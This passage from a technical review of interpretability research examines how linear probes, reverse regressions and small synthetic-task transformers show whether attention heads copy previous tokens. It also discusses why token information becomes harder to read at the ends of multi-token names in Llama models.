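Assume that the two vectors are independent and that every coordinate has mean zero and variance 1. In each coordinate, the covariance between h and x(t−1) is a and the variance of h is 1 + a², so the best linear probe recovers

R² = a² / (1 + a²)

| Strength a | R² for the previous token | R² for the current token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

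The two values always add up to 1, so a better reading of one token means a worse reading of the other. Two independent 768-dimensional vectors have 1,536 dimensions between them and their sum has 768, so addition is another case of rank loss.

If the model writes the copy into a separate subspace, R² for the previous token is 1 at any copy strength above zero. This requires x(t) to leave some directions unused, which Elhage and colleagues' finding about embeddings makes plausible. The two subspaces needn't be at right angles. For example, if the current token varies only along (1, 0) and the copy goes along (1, 1), the second coordinate contains only the copy. A very small angle between the subspaces has the same effect as a small gain, because only a small part of the copy then lies outside the current token's subspace.

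Classification doesn't always rescue the plain sum, as it did with the head's output. Take two tokens u and v with embeddings e(u) and e(v), and order the four possible sums by how much of e(v) each contains:

| Previous token | Current token | Amount of e(v) in h |
|---|---|---|
| u | u | 0 |
| v | u | a |
| u | v | 1 |
| v | v | 1 + a |

All four sums lie on a straight line, which a linear classifier choosing between u and v can split at only one point. The classifier can identify the previous token every time only if a and 1 + a fall on one side of the split and 0 and 1 on the other, which requires a to be greater than 1. At a = 1, "u v" and "v u" give exactly the same vector. At a = 0.5, the correct answers alternate between u and v along the line, so even a probe trained on unlimited data must get at least one of the four wrong.

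A probe can therefore be accurate on a head's output and less accurate on the residual stream immediately afterwards, even though nothing has deleted the copy. Its accuracy can also rise in a later layer if that layer weakens the current token's embedding. Both effects follow from the assumed sum. Experiments are needed to tell whether a trained model resembles the plain sum or the separate-subspace case.

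### Applying the old probe without retraining

If retraining the probe hides the matrix's effect, one can instead train the probe on the activations before the multiplication, freeze its weights and test it on the activations afterwards. Its scores are then P M h + b, which depend on M.

A useful test for previous-token copying is to train a probe to predict a token from its own embedding, then apply it to the attention head's output at the next position. If the probe predicts token t−1 from the head's output at position t, the head has written that token in roughly its original format. The test works poorly on the full residual stream at t because the probe will mostly predict the current token.

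A frozen regression probe is quite sensitive to a change of directions. If M turns every vector by an angle θ, a probe that was perfect before the turn scores

R² = 2 cos θ − 1

That is 0.73 at 30 degrees, zero at 60 and −3 at 180, where the matrix flips every sign. A classifier still works after much larger rotations than a 30-degree one. If there are 50,000 random token directions in 768 dimensions and the matrix turns each one towards a direction unrelated to the other tokens, the correct token usually keeps the highest score until the angle reaches about 80 degrees.

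So a frozen classifier that still works doesn't prove that the matrix is the identity. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found similar tolerance in real models on a different task. He trained probes on four base models to separate harmful from harmless prompts, then applied them unchanged to models fine-tuned from those bases. Fine-tuning had rotated the direction between the two classes by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the models fine-tuned on another model's reasoning, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation between the classes, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the rotation alone.

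When a frozen probe fails, the result is also ambiguous. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe trained on hidden states under one prompt scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on those states, but between 0.16 and 0.73 on states under an optimised prompt. Retraining the probe brought the scores back to between 0.74 and 0.80, so the information was still readable. But padding the original prompt to the same length lowered the scores similarly. The drop therefore showed that the activations had changed, but not that the optimised prompt had a special effect.

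Probes can also fail to transfer between layers. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) applied probes trained at each layer to every other layer. Early-layer probes worked poorly on late layers and vice versa, while probes from layer 26 onwards were largely interchangeable. If previous-token probes showed this pattern, it would not establish that the late layers had copied the token again, because they might only have re-encoded it.

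### Predicting the new probe from the matrix

A stricter test uses the model's own weights. If the matrix M accounts for the change between two sites, and P is a probe trained before M, then P M⁻¹ should work after M without retraining. Lee and Kondor confirmed this on synthetic data in which four sets of 64-dimensional activations differed only by random affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a shift). Their linear probe had an R² of 0.853 on the set it was trained on and the same R² on the other three after they converted it algebraically.

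An OV matrix has no inverse, but the nearest-vector rule works without one. For each token i, the vector the head should write is p(i) = OV · e(i), where e(i) is the token's embedding after normalisation. The rule picks the token whose p(i) is nearest to the head's output h(t). This classifier needs no training data, so its accuracy can't come from learning which words tend to follow which. If it does as well as a trained probe, the known matrix is enough to explain what the trained probe detects. If the trained probe does much better, it is probably using something else, such as a second attended token or information from the surrounding text. Vectors from a different head's OV matrix make a good control, since they should give much lower accuracy.

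When no single known matrix connects two sites, a researcher can fit one. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) fits affine maps between the residual streams of two Pythia models of different sizes. A probe trained on the smaller model and transferred through such a map was about as accurate on the larger model as a probe trained there. *Activation Transport Operators* (2025) fits maps of limited rank from earlier residual vectors to later ones, to test whether a later feature was carried over linearly through a small number of dimensions.

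A fitted map is weaker evidence than a known matrix because, like a probe, it can rely on common word pairs such as "San Francisco". Fitting and testing the map on random token sequences would rule out that explanation.

### Regressing the activation on the tokens

All the tests so far predict a token from an activation. The regression can also go the other way:

h(t) = B₀ e(t) + B₁ e(t−1) + B₂ e(t−2) + c + r(t)

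Least squares estimates the matrices B₀, B₁ and B₂ and the constant vector c, and r(t) is the part that no linear combination of the three tokens explains. B₁ estimates the map applied to the previous token. An identity map and a scrambling matrix give different estimates of B₁, even though a retrained probe can't distinguish them.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, call the score of such a regression reverse predictivity:

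R²(reverse) = 1 − (variance of r) / (variance of h)

A small simulation shows what reverse R² adds to an ordinary probe. Two hidden numbers pass through a fixed random transformation and then a small MLP, and a linear probe is trained to recover them from the MLP's output. With about 100 units or more, the probe recovered them almost perfectly even from an untrained MLP, but reverse R² stayed near 0.2. The hidden numbers were readable but made up little of the activation, which was mostly nonlinear functions of them. Trained MLPs with 1,024 units had a reverse R² of 0.78, or 0.99 with a penalty on large weights, and the ordinary probe scored 1.000 on both.

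A copy can be present even when the reverse score is low. If a head writes the previous token into a separate subspace at a tenth of the current token's strength, the copy accounts for about 1% of the variance, but a probe can still read it perfectly. Kutluozen and colleagues also show that reverse R² with r independent predictors can't exceed the share of variance in the activation's r strongest directions. Dividing reverse R² by this ceiling makes scores from different models easier to compare.

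Fitting all the nearby tokens at once removes much of the guessing problem, because in a least-squares fit B₁ depends only on the part of e(t−1) that the other predictors can't linearly predict. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) makes this point about its own version of the method. If an activation holds only the current token, an ordinary probe may still predict the previous token well because some word pairs are common, but the joint regression gives B₁ = 0. This fails if the current vector exactly determines the previous one, as in the earlier example s(t) = W s(t−1) with a single W. An activation equal to s(t) is then fitted equally well by B₀ = I with B₁ = 0 and by B₀ = 0 with B₁ = W.

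Cagnetta and Acevedo applied the regression to a five-layer transformer trained on artificial sentences. A tree of hidden symbols generates each sentence, and each hidden symbol produces two symbols below it according to fixed rules. They regressed the activations on all 63 symbols in the tree, including the 32 visible tokens. After the first layer, the hidden symbol that produced the first two tokens accounted for 99.1% of the variance at position 2, and the individual tokens accounted for about 0.2%.

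Attention must have brought token 1 into position 2 for this to happen, but the result is a code for the pair rather than a copy of token 1. An ordinary previous-token probe would still beat chance. Each hidden symbol has only 8 possible pairs, so the best guess is right at least one time in eight, compared with one in 32 for a blind guess. The joint regression can distinguish a copy from a pair code because it includes the hidden symbol as a predictor. Nobody can list the hidden symbols for ordinary text, and with only the visible tokens as predictors, part of the pair code would end up in r(t).

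Their results also show that a symbol's share of the variance doesn't determine how well a probe can read it. In the third layer, a linear probe could read one hidden symbol perfectly even though that symbol took up less than about 10% of the variance. Wherever the activation encoded the two symbols below a hidden symbol, a probe recovered 11% to 23% of the hidden symbol's variance merely because it is correlated with those two.

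Predicting a 768-wide activation from a separate vector for each of 50,000 tokens at three offsets requires about 115 million coefficients, and the vectors for rare tokens are poorly estimated. Using token embeddings as predictors reduces this to under 2 million coefficients, but requires assuming that the same matrix works for every token. Comparing the two fits on held-out text would test that assumption.

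A large r(t) can also come from attention that changes with context. For example, a head might copy the previous token perfectly in half of all contexts, chosen independently of the token, and write nothing in the other half. The regression would then fit a map of half strength, which would explain only 50% of the variance in the head's output.

### What each result permits

| Result | Permitted conclusion | Still open |
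|---|---|---|
| Retrained probe scores the same before and after the matrix | The matrix kept what the probe needs | Whether it changed the format |
| Retrained probe scores lower after the matrix | The token is harder to read at this site | Rank loss, noise, overlap with other tokens, or a badly fitted probe |
| Regression is poor but classification is near perfect | Tokens stay distinct in the activation | How much of each token's vector survived |
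| Frozen probe still works | The relevant directions moved little enough for this probe | Whether the map is the identity |
| Frozen probe fails, retrained probe works | The token is readable in a different format | What changed the format |
| Probe computed from the OV matrix matches a trained one | That matrix can account for what the trained probe reads | Whether later layers use it |
| B₁ is large and r(t) is small | The activation is close to a fixed linear mix of nearby tokens | Which head or heads wrote it |
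| r(t) is large | A fixed linear mix of these tokens is an incomplete description | Nonlinearity, changing attention, or tokens further back |

### In what sense the residual stream is linear

The table assumes that a matrix multiplication, or a sum of several, connects the sites. Much of a transformer doesn't fit this assumption, even though Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as having a "deeply linear structure". They mean that sublayers only add to the stream, and that each one reads from it and writes to it through matrices. One can therefore multiply one layer's writing matrix by a later layer's reading matrix to see how strongly the two layers are connected. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights.

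*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the residual stream is linear only in a weak sense. The stream at a late layer is the sum of all earlier outputs, but it isn't a linear function of the stream at an earlier layer. Adding a vector v to the stream changes the input to every later MLP and attention sublayer, and these respond nonlinearly, so the final change is generally neither v nor a simple function of v. Even a network without a residual stream is linear in the weak sense, because its state is a weighted sum of its sublayers' outputs, with a weight of one on the latest and zero on the rest.

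The two positions are compatible, but the objection matters more for probing. The invariance proof covers the step through O, and also the unembedding if no two final states give the same scores. It doesn't cover the step through V, which is linear but loses dimensions. A whole attention sublayer is linear only if its attention weights are held fixed. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, which removes one dimension, and then divides by a number that differs from token to token. That division can't change which class a classifier with no constant term b picks, but it does change the output of a regression probe.

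MLPs are the hardest step to treat as a matrix. If an MLP were exactly linear, with matrix W, the stream after it would be (I + W) h plus a constant, and a retrained probe would score the same before and after the MLP whenever I + W had an inverse. Whipp measured how well a linear fit predicts each MLP's output. R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.996 across the 12 layers of GPT-2 and from 0.45 to 0.99 in Pythia-160m, with no pattern common to both. Even the 0.996 is misleading, because one output direction dominated the variance in that layer and R² for the median output coordinate was only 0.16. If the copied token lies outside the dominant direction, the high R² is almost no evidence that the MLP acts linearly on it.

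How well a linear map fits also depends on the inputs. *Variance Is Not Importance* fitted linear maps to whole blocks of Mistral 7B, and R² rose from 0.17 in the first block to 0.93 in the last. Replacing five blocks in sequence reduced R² from 0.94 to 0.60, partly because each replacement changed the inputs to the next block.

The best-fitting matrix also does not necessarily describe how a layer responds to a small change. It matches the layer's average slope if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, but the residual stream does not. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) compared a direction derived from the least-squares fit with the one given by the average slope. Their cosine similarity was 0.98 on synthetic Gaussian-like inputs and 0.44 on real hidden states. A matrix fitted to ordinary text may therefore predict an MLP's output well but mispredict what happens when someone alters the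 copied token.

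## Results in small models trained on synthetic sequences

Training small transformers on synthetic data avoids several of these problems. The researcher writes the rule that generates the sequences, so they know what a probe could guess from the current token and which earlier tokens the model needs. Most of this work studies in-context learning, where the input contains examples of an unfamiliar rule and the model has to apply it without any change to its weights.

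### Why an example and its answer must share a vector

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, trained transformers on linear regression problems. Each problem has its own random matrix W and N examples (uᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = W uᵢ, followed by a test input u. The model has to predict W u. In most of the experiments there were 10 examples, each with 10 input numbers and one output number.

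One way to solve such a problem is gradient descent on the squared error. Starting from a guess of zero for W, a single step with learning rate η gives the estimate (η/N) Σ yᵢuᵢᵀ, so the prediction for the test input is

prediction = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (uᵢ · u)

An attention head without the softmax computes a sum of this form. The score uᵢ · u compares a key at example i with the query at the test position, and yᵢ is the value the head moves. But the key and the value both come from the vector at one position, so that vector has to contain both uᵢ and yᵢ. If they are in separate tokens, the head can't use a score computed at one position to weight a value stored at another.

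When the researchers put uᵢ and yᵢ into one token themselves, a single linear attention layer learned weights that matched this construction, apart from a scaling factor. One layer isn't enough when uᵢ and yᵢ are separate tokens. In *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on alternating inputs and answers. Its test error was 1.01, about the same as a trivial guess.

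To find out whether a deeper model would merge the tokens by itself, von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on alternating tokens. Its loss matched one step of gradient descent, whereas models that received merged tokens generally did better than one step per layer. This suggests that the first layer was occupied with something else. Partial derivatives of the first layer's output pointed to what that was. Before the loss fell to the level of gradient descent, the output at each token became sensitive to the neighbouring token and stayed insensitive to the others. (The neighbour was the next token, not the previous one, because these models could also attend forwards.)

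They call these findings preliminary. A derivative shows that the output depends on the neighbour, but not that a linear probe could recover it.

### Reading earlier inputs after the first layer

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, ran the probe. ("Mesa-optimization" here means an optimisation procedure that a model learns to carry out internally.) They trained models to predict the next vector in sequences that follow

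s(t+1) = W s(t) + noise

with a new random orthogonal W for every sequence. There are no separate examples and answers in this data. Each vector is the answer to the one before it and the input for the one after it, so one step of gradient descent now predicts

prediction = η Σⱼ s(j) (s(j−1) · s(t)),  with j running from 2 to t

At every position j, the head needs s(j−1) for the key and s(j) for the value. The theory therefore predicts that an early layer copies each input into the next position's vector, which is called token binding.

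The main model had seven layers with four softmax attention heads each, plus MLPs and layer normalisation. Each sequence contained 50 vectors of 10 numbers, and the residual stream was 40 numbers wide. The researchers fitted linear regressions to predict each earlier input from the first layer's output at position 50.

After training, the linear probe recovered s(49) almost perfectly, but its error rose quickly for s(48) and anything earlier. Since W differs between sequences, the probe can't have computed s(49) from s(50). With a single fixed W and little noise, s(48) would be close to Wᵀ s(49), so a linear probe could recover several earlier vectors from one copy. Because W varies here, a single copy should produce low error at offset −1 and high error at −2, which matches the results.

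The result changed when the model received only partial observations of the system. The system's internal state had 15 numbers, and each observation consisted of 5 random combinations of them. The probe's error now stayed low for the observations at positions 49, 48, 47 and 46.

A longer record helps because one observation of 5 numbers can't determine a state of 15. A stack of k observations contains 5k numbers, which generally determine the state once 5k reaches 15. The next stack is then a linear function of the current one, so the model can again estimate a matrix by least squares. Without noise, three observations would be enough. The trained model kept at least five, including the current one, and the extra observations may still be useful because they help average out noise.

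In a third family of sequences, each vector went through a fixed nonlinear network before being multiplied by W. In models trained on these sequences, linear probes on early layers recovered the transformed versions of both the current and the previous vector. The models therefore copy a computed feature of the previous input into the current token's hidden state, and may not need to copy the raw input.

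### Attention maps, gradients and linear replacements

A low probe error doesn't show how the previous input got into the current token's hidden state. Von Oswald and colleagues ran three other tests on the same kind of model.

They first averaged the first layer's attention weights over 2,048 sequences. The heads attended almost entirely to the current and previous positions. Although averages can hide a lot of variation, no attention weight can exceed 1, so a weight that averages nearly 1 must be nearly 1 in almost every sequence. An average that high is good evidence that a head attends by position regardless of content.

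The second test measures gradient sensitivity. For each earlier position j, it computes

sensitivity(t, j) = ‖∂f(t) / ∂s(j)‖

where f(t) is the first layer's output at position t. For a single head with fixed attention weights, and leaving normalisation aside, the derivative with respect to an earlier input is just A(t, j) times the OV matrix and the embedding matrix. In the fully observed task, sensitivity was high for the current and previous inputs. Under partial observation it was high for several previous inputs, in agreement with the probes.

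Gradient sensitivity and probes have different weaknesses, so it helps to use both. A derivative measures the effect of changing one input while the others stay fixed, so correlations between neighbouring inputs can't produce a false positive. But its norm can be large even if the head passes on only one of the ten numbers in s(t−1), whereas a regression probe has to recover all ten to get a low error.

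For the third test, the researchers replaced softmax attention with linear attention, one layer at a time. They recorded a layer's inputs and outputs, trained a linear attention layer to produce the same outputs from those inputs, put it in place of the original and measured the model's loss. They tested input vectors of 4 to 60 numbers, with sequences four times as long as the vectors. For large enough vectors, the replacement worked well from the second layer onwards. It failed for the first layer at every size.

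Copying the previous token exactly is hard for linear attention because the rank of its attention weights is limited. Without the softmax, each weight is the dot product of a query and a key, so if queries and keys have d numbers each, the table of weights for a sequence of T positions has rank at most d. To copy exactly, the table needs a 1 at every (t, t−1) and a 0 at every other position up to t. Rows 2 to T and columns 1 to T−1 then form a matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros below it, which has rank T−1 whatever the entries for future positions are. The longest sequences in this test had 240 positions, so a single linear head would need queries and keys of at least 239 numbers to copy exactly.

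Softmax attention can select the previous token using two dimensions. If the positions are points on a circle, a query can point at the previous position, and scaling up the scores brings that position's weight as close to 1 as desired.

This fits the result with alternating tokens, where the model wouldn't train until its first layer had a softmax. However, *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* gives a construction in which a linear head merges the tokens using positional encodings, so linear attention isn't ruled out in principle for short sequences. The replacement test also doesn't identify copying by itself, because any layer with sharply selective attention would be hard to imitate linearly. The evidence for where the first layer attends comes from the attention maps.

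Von Oswald and colleagues designed a "mesa-layer", an attention layer that solves a least-squares problem over all the keys and values so far. A two-layer model with softmax attention followed by a mesa-layer bound neighbouring inputs much as the seven-layer model did. When both layers were mesa-layers, the probes and gradients showed weaker, less clear binding. So even on a task that rewards binding, how cleanly a model binds inputs depends on whether its first layer can easily pick out a single position.

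### What later layers compute from the pairs

Probes on the later layers recovered two quantities that no amount of copying could supply. One was the next vector, s(t+1), which isn't in the context yet. The other was the preconditioned input

p(t) = (S Sᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹ s(t)

where the columns of S are the inputs s(1) to s(t−1) and λ is a constant that sets the strength of regularisation. The inverse corrects for the fact that the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. If a head uses p(t) in place of s(t) as its query, a single step of gradient descent from zero gives the regularised least-squares prediction.

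Accuracy for both targets improved with depth and with context length. The improvement with context length distinguishes them from copying. A copy of s(t−1) depends on one earlier input, so it should be about as accurate at position 10 as at position 50, whereas an estimate of W needs many pairs and keeps improving as more arrive.

The probe for the next vector is weak evidence for any particular algorithm, because the next vector should become readable in any model that predicts well. The preconditioned input, p(t), is a more specific target, but being able to read it doesn't establish that the model uses it. The researchers also used a six-step approximation of the inverse as their target.

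The researchers got more direct evidence from simplified models with linear attention, which they trained on tokens that already contained both s(t) and s(t−1). Single-layer models learned weights very close to the gradient-descent construction, and averaging the learned weights with the constructed ones left the loss almost unchanged. Six-layer models were more complicated, but 16 numbers per head, instead of 3,200, described them with little loss. Because the inputs were already paired, these experiments test how models use the pairs, not whether they copy earlier tokens to form them.

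An induction head also starts from bound tokens. On numerical data, it would find the earlier input most similar to s(t) and return the input that followed it. This requires sharply selective softmax attention in the later layers too. The linear replacements suggest that the later layers don't work that way when the inputs are wide. Evidence for token binding can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both need the same first layer.

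### A compressed past instead of separate copies

It is natural to picture a model that remembers five observations as having five slots in its residual stream. von Oswald and colleagues show that a model with limited space might do better without slots. Suppose it has d numbers available for storing the past. Any linear way of filling them can be written as

record(t) = E · [s(1), s(2), …, s(t)]

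where the observations are stacked into one long vector and E is an encoding matrix with d rows. If E consists of identity blocks for the last k observations and zeros elsewhere, the record contains k separate copies. With other choices of E, each stored number is a weighted sum over many observations.

They prove that with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, the best prediction of the next observation is still a linear function of the record, whatever E is. They also describe how to search for the best E, the one whose prediction comes closest to the prediction from the entire past. The best E may well keep partial information about many observations rather than complete information about a few. The derivation concerns what would be optimal and doesn't establish that trained models store the past this way.

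The encoding matrix matters for reading probe results. Assume that the observations are independent and that every number in them has variance 1. If E has full rank, the R² values for all the individual numbers then add up to exactly d. A small example has one number per observation and two numbers of storage:

| Stored numbers | R² for s(t) | R² for s(t−1) | R² for s(t−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s(t) and s(t−1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
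| s(t) + s(t−1) and s(t) − s(t−1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| s(t) + ½ s(t−2) and s(t−1) + ½ s(t−2) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

A probe cannot distinguish the first two rows because an invertible matrix connects them. The third row is real compression, which the probe does detect, since no observation is perfectly readable and the oldest is partly readable. A sharp drop in accuracy at some offset therefore suggests that the model stores a few observations completely, whether in separate slots or mixed together, while a gradual decline suggests compression.

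The experiments on partial observation included residual streams with widths from 5 to 80 numbers. Storing five observations of 5 numbers each takes 25 numbers, and a stream of width 5 has room for the equivalent of one observation. Consistent with this limit, earlier observations became clearer and more stable in the probes as the width grew.

The short memory in the fully observed task is more likely due to the task requiring only pairs of inputs than to a lack of space. A stream of width 40 could hold four 10-number inputs, but only two were readable after the first layer. However, the later layers also need some of that space for their own results.

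### Copying inputs first and features later

Guo and colleagues designed a task in which a model should copy twice. The next vector depends on the last three:

s(t+1) = Wᵀ Φ(s(t−2), s(t−1), s(t)) + noise

Here Φ is a random two-layer network that is fixed throughout training, W changes with every sequence, and Φ(t) is the output of Φ at position t. To compute Φ(t), the model first has to copy s(t−1) and s(t−2) to position t. To estimate W, it then has to copy Φ(t−1) to position t, because s(t) is the target for Φ(t−1).

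The transformer had 12 layers, 8 heads per layer and a residual stream of 256 numbers. The input vectors had 20 numbers each and Φ(t) had 80. The researchers fitted their probes by ordinary least squares on 2,304 sequences of 41 positions (about 94,000 activations) and tested them on 256 more sequences. They divided each error by the mean square of the target, so a probe that always predicts zero would score 1. They used the raw current input as a control.

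Φ first multiplies s(t−1) by a matrix B, and a probe may not be able to distinguish copying from this linear mixing. They therefore probed for the product B s(t−1) rather than s(t−1) itself.

Both targets should give the same score in this experiment because B has orthonormal columns and so preserves lengths. As with any retrained linear probe, the result doesn't show which form the model stores.

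The information appeared in this order:

- s(t−1) became readable at layer 3.
- s(t−2) became readable at layer 4, slightly less accurately.
- Layer 4 also seemed to compute Φ(t) apart from its final normalisation, and the error for the normalised version kept falling until layer 6.
- Φ(t−1) was readable at position t too, but Φ(t−2) and older features weren't copied at all.

Copying is a simpler explanation for the presence of Φ(t−1) at position t than recomputation. To recompute Φ(t−1), the model would also need s(t−3), which is not used in Φ(t). The absence of Φ(t−2) is consistent with copying, since the task doesn't require that feature at position t.

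The layer numbers are less certain than the list of what was copied. When the researchers reduced the output of Φ from 80 numbers to 20, all the past inputs and intermediate steps were most readable at layer 4. Their theoretical construction copies the raw inputs in the first layer, which the trained model didn't do. Because the probes read the residual stream only after complete layers, they can't separate what attention brought in at layer 4 from what the MLP then did with it.

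Guo and colleagues found a similar order in a regression task with alternating inputs and answers, where each answer was a random linear function of a feature Φ(uᵢ). Φ(uᵢ) was most readable at the input's own token somewhere between layers 1 and 5, later for deeper versions of Φ. It became readable at the following answer token around layers 5 and 6. A probe can't recover Φ(uᵢ) from the answer alone, because the answer is a single number computed with a coefficient vector that changes every time. The probe's error was higher at the answer token than at the input token, so the copy seems to have lost some information.

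They then cut one trained model after layer 4 and trained a small new input layer to feed a plain linear regression task to layers 5 to 12. When the input layer was a one-layer transformer, the upper layers solved the task almost optimally. With a linear input layer they did worse, but still clearly better than chance, and copying each input into its answer token by hand helped only slightly. Since a linear input layer moves nothing between tokens, the upper layers must be able to do some of the binding themselves, so the division between lower layers that copy and upper layers that learn isn't strict.

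### Copies that the model doesn't need

If a previous-token head attends by position, it should copy the previous token even when the copy is useless. von Oswald and colleagues found behaviour that fits this. Without further training, they gave the models trained on s(t+1) = W s(t) ordinary regression examples in the order input, answer, input, answer. With n examples, there are n correct neighbouring pairs, in which an answer follows its own input, and n−1 spurious ones, in which an unrelated new input follows an answer.

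The models learned from the examples, but less well than they could have, and their error rose briefly before falling. Ordinary least squares gave a similar curve when the researchers ran it on the same mixture of correct and spurious pairs. Performance improved considerably when the researchers inserted a separator after every example and tuned its vector. The models seem to have kept binding every neighbouring pair, even though this hurts performance on this task. This evidence doesn't depend on a probe, but it is indirect, because another mechanism might also produce a brief rise in error.

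Whether unneeded information survives into the upper layers appears to vary. In the regression task, Guo and colleagues found that the features became harder to read again in the upper layers, especially at the first four positions. In a harder version, each sequence used one of three feature networks, and the model had to infer which. With little noise in the data, probes could read all three sets of features about equally well in the lower layers, but in the upper layers they read the relevant set best. By the last layer, they could read the other two no better than from the raw input.

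With five times as much noise, the upper layers did not clearly favor any one network, and the last layer still contained the predictions based on all three. Guo and colleagues conjecture that the model drops the wrong candidates early when the data are clean and otherwise finishes all three calculations before selecting one, but they say this needs further study. A feature that a probe can read in a late layer may therefore belong to an alternative that the model has already discarded or is about to discard.

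### How much depends on the choice of data

These experiments show that training on next-vector prediction alone can produce token binding. They can't show how common it is elsewhere, because the researchers chose tasks that are hard to solve without it.

In a control experiment, von Oswald and colleagues trained linear-attention models on sequences that all shared a single W, so the models could learn W during training and apply it directly to s(t). Even a one-layer model did far better than a step of gradient descent, its weights had less recognisable structure, and probes for the preconditioned input found little. These models received bound tokens as input, so the experiment doesn't test whether binding would have developed. Binding would have been of little use, since a model that has learned W can predict s(t+1) from s(t) alone. In another variation, W changed between sequences but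 shrank the vectors instead of rotating them, and the models still showed the signs of gradient descent.

The architecture also affects the results. In the seven-layer models, position information enters only through the first layer's queries and keys. This makes the first layer the easiest place for a head to attend to the previous position, which may partly explain why the copy appears there rather than at layer 3, where it appears in the model that Guo and colleagues probed. The layer where a small model copies is therefore a poor guide to where a language model will copy.

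A near-zero regression error on ten-number vectors is not a benchmark for how accurately a classifier should name the previous token in English, because the classifier has to choose among tens of thousands of candidates.

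## Results in language models, layer by layer

The most detailed layer-by-layer results for large language models come from probes that Feucht and colleagues trained on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. In the early layers, the tokens that make up a name become much harder to read from the hidden state at its last position. The researchers had thought that the hidden state at "Wars" in "Star Wars" might hold a readable record of "Star", because a model's information about a name collects at its last token, such as the "le" in "The Space Needle".

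### The shape of the accuracy curves

On unseen text from the Pile, accuracy for the previous and current tokens declines gradually through the layers of Llama-2-7b, while accuracy for the next token rises. Feucht and colleagues plot these results as curves and give almost no percentages, so this section mostly describes the shapes of the curves.

Feucht and colleagues then tested the same probes on CounterFact, a set of short factual prompts such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". They kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, 5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b. At the last token of the subject (here, "Mount Passel"), the probes' accuracy drops sharply in the early layers, for both the preceding tokens and the current one. It doesn't drop this way at the other tokens in these prompts. In their summary, the researchers put the change at around layer 10.

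The drop also appears at the ends of names in Wikipedia articles, so the short templates of CounterFact don't explain it. It also appears at the ends of words with several tokens, such as "intermittent", in a test that covered 80,606 last tokens for Llama-2-7b and 91,935 for Llama-3-8b. However, Feucht and colleagues found the words by splitting the text at white space, which leaves a comma or full stop attached to the word before it. Some of these "last tokens" are therefore presumably punctuation marks, and the curve may mix them with the actual ends of words.

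When a subject is a single token, the previous token lies outside the name, and the probes recover it at rates near 100%, even excluding cases where it is the start-of-text marker. This is higher than the rate at tokens outside subjects. Subjects of two or three tokens show the drop. The previous token can therefore remain recoverable from the hidden state at the end of a name, and this seems to depend on whether that token belongs to the same name.

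Token frequency confounds this comparison. The word before a one-token name is probably often a common word like "of" or "in", which appears thousands of times in the probe's training data, while the token before the last token of a longer name is often a rare fragment. But rarity alone can't explain a drop between layers, because the tokens are equally rare at every layer.

Besides comparing sequence counts, Feucht and colleagues argue that a shortage of names in the probes' training data would also have lowered accuracy at the first and middle tokens of names, and that this didn't happen. But one appendix of their paper reports a smaller drop at those tokens, while the next appendix and a figure caption report none. If accuracy did drop there, a shortage of names could explain part of the larger drop at last tokens.

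### A score for finding words by their drop

To see whether the drop picks out individual words, Feucht and colleagues turned it into a score. Let δ(t, i) be the probability that the probe gives to the correct token t+i at layer 1, minus the corresponding probability at layer 9. For a sequence of n tokens from position p to position q, the score is

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σₜ Σᵢ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n),  with t from p to q and i = −2, −1

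The sign is plus if token t+i is inside the sequence and minus if it comes before the sequence. A sequence scores well if its own tokens become harder to read and the tokens before it don't.

Researchers split 500 Wikipedia articles into the highest-scoring sequences and kept those that occurred more than once. For Llama-2-7b, this produced 1,808 sequences. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but they included only 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences were words or names. Many of the others were phrases like "gold medalists". These may also be units of meaning for that model, but nobody has a reference list to check this against. The drop is clear on average, but it doesn't reliably identify individual words.

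The published formula also implies that information about earlier tokens becomes more readable with depth at some positions, which the word "erasure" obscures. For a sequence of two tokens, only δ(q, 0) and one of the four other terms concern tokens inside the sequence. Each term can be at most 1, so the score can't exceed 2/5 = 0.4 unless the preceding text becomes easier to read between layers 1 and 9. But the two-token word "storm" scores 0.716 on average over four occurrences, so the probability of the correct preceding tokens must have risen by at least 0.53 on average over the three remaining terms.

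### What could make accuracy fall

Feucht and colleagues trained a new probe at each layer, so the drop can't come from applying the same rotation to every hidden state. Several other explanations remain, and they have very different implications for copying.

The model may delete the tokens by writing the negatives of their stored vectors. This fits the fall in accuracy for the current token. Its embedding was in the residual stream before the first layer, so no head had to copy it there, and a failure to copy can't explain why it becomes unreadable.

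A probe's score can also drop while the copy stays unchanged, because other information builds up in the same directions and obscures it as noise would. This would explain a drop specific to the ends of names only if the early layers wrote unusually strong outputs there. That is plausible, because the drop happens at roughly the same stage where earlier work found models adding facts about a name.

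Feucht and colleagues favor a third reading, in which the model merges the tokens into a representation of the whole word or name. Llama-2-7b receives "patrolling" as "pat" and "rolling", neither of which has much to do with the word's meaning. If the model replaced these fragments with a single vector for the word, unrelated to its spelling, that vector would still determine both tokens, because no other word has it. But a linear probe trained without "patrolling" could not recover "pat" from the vector.

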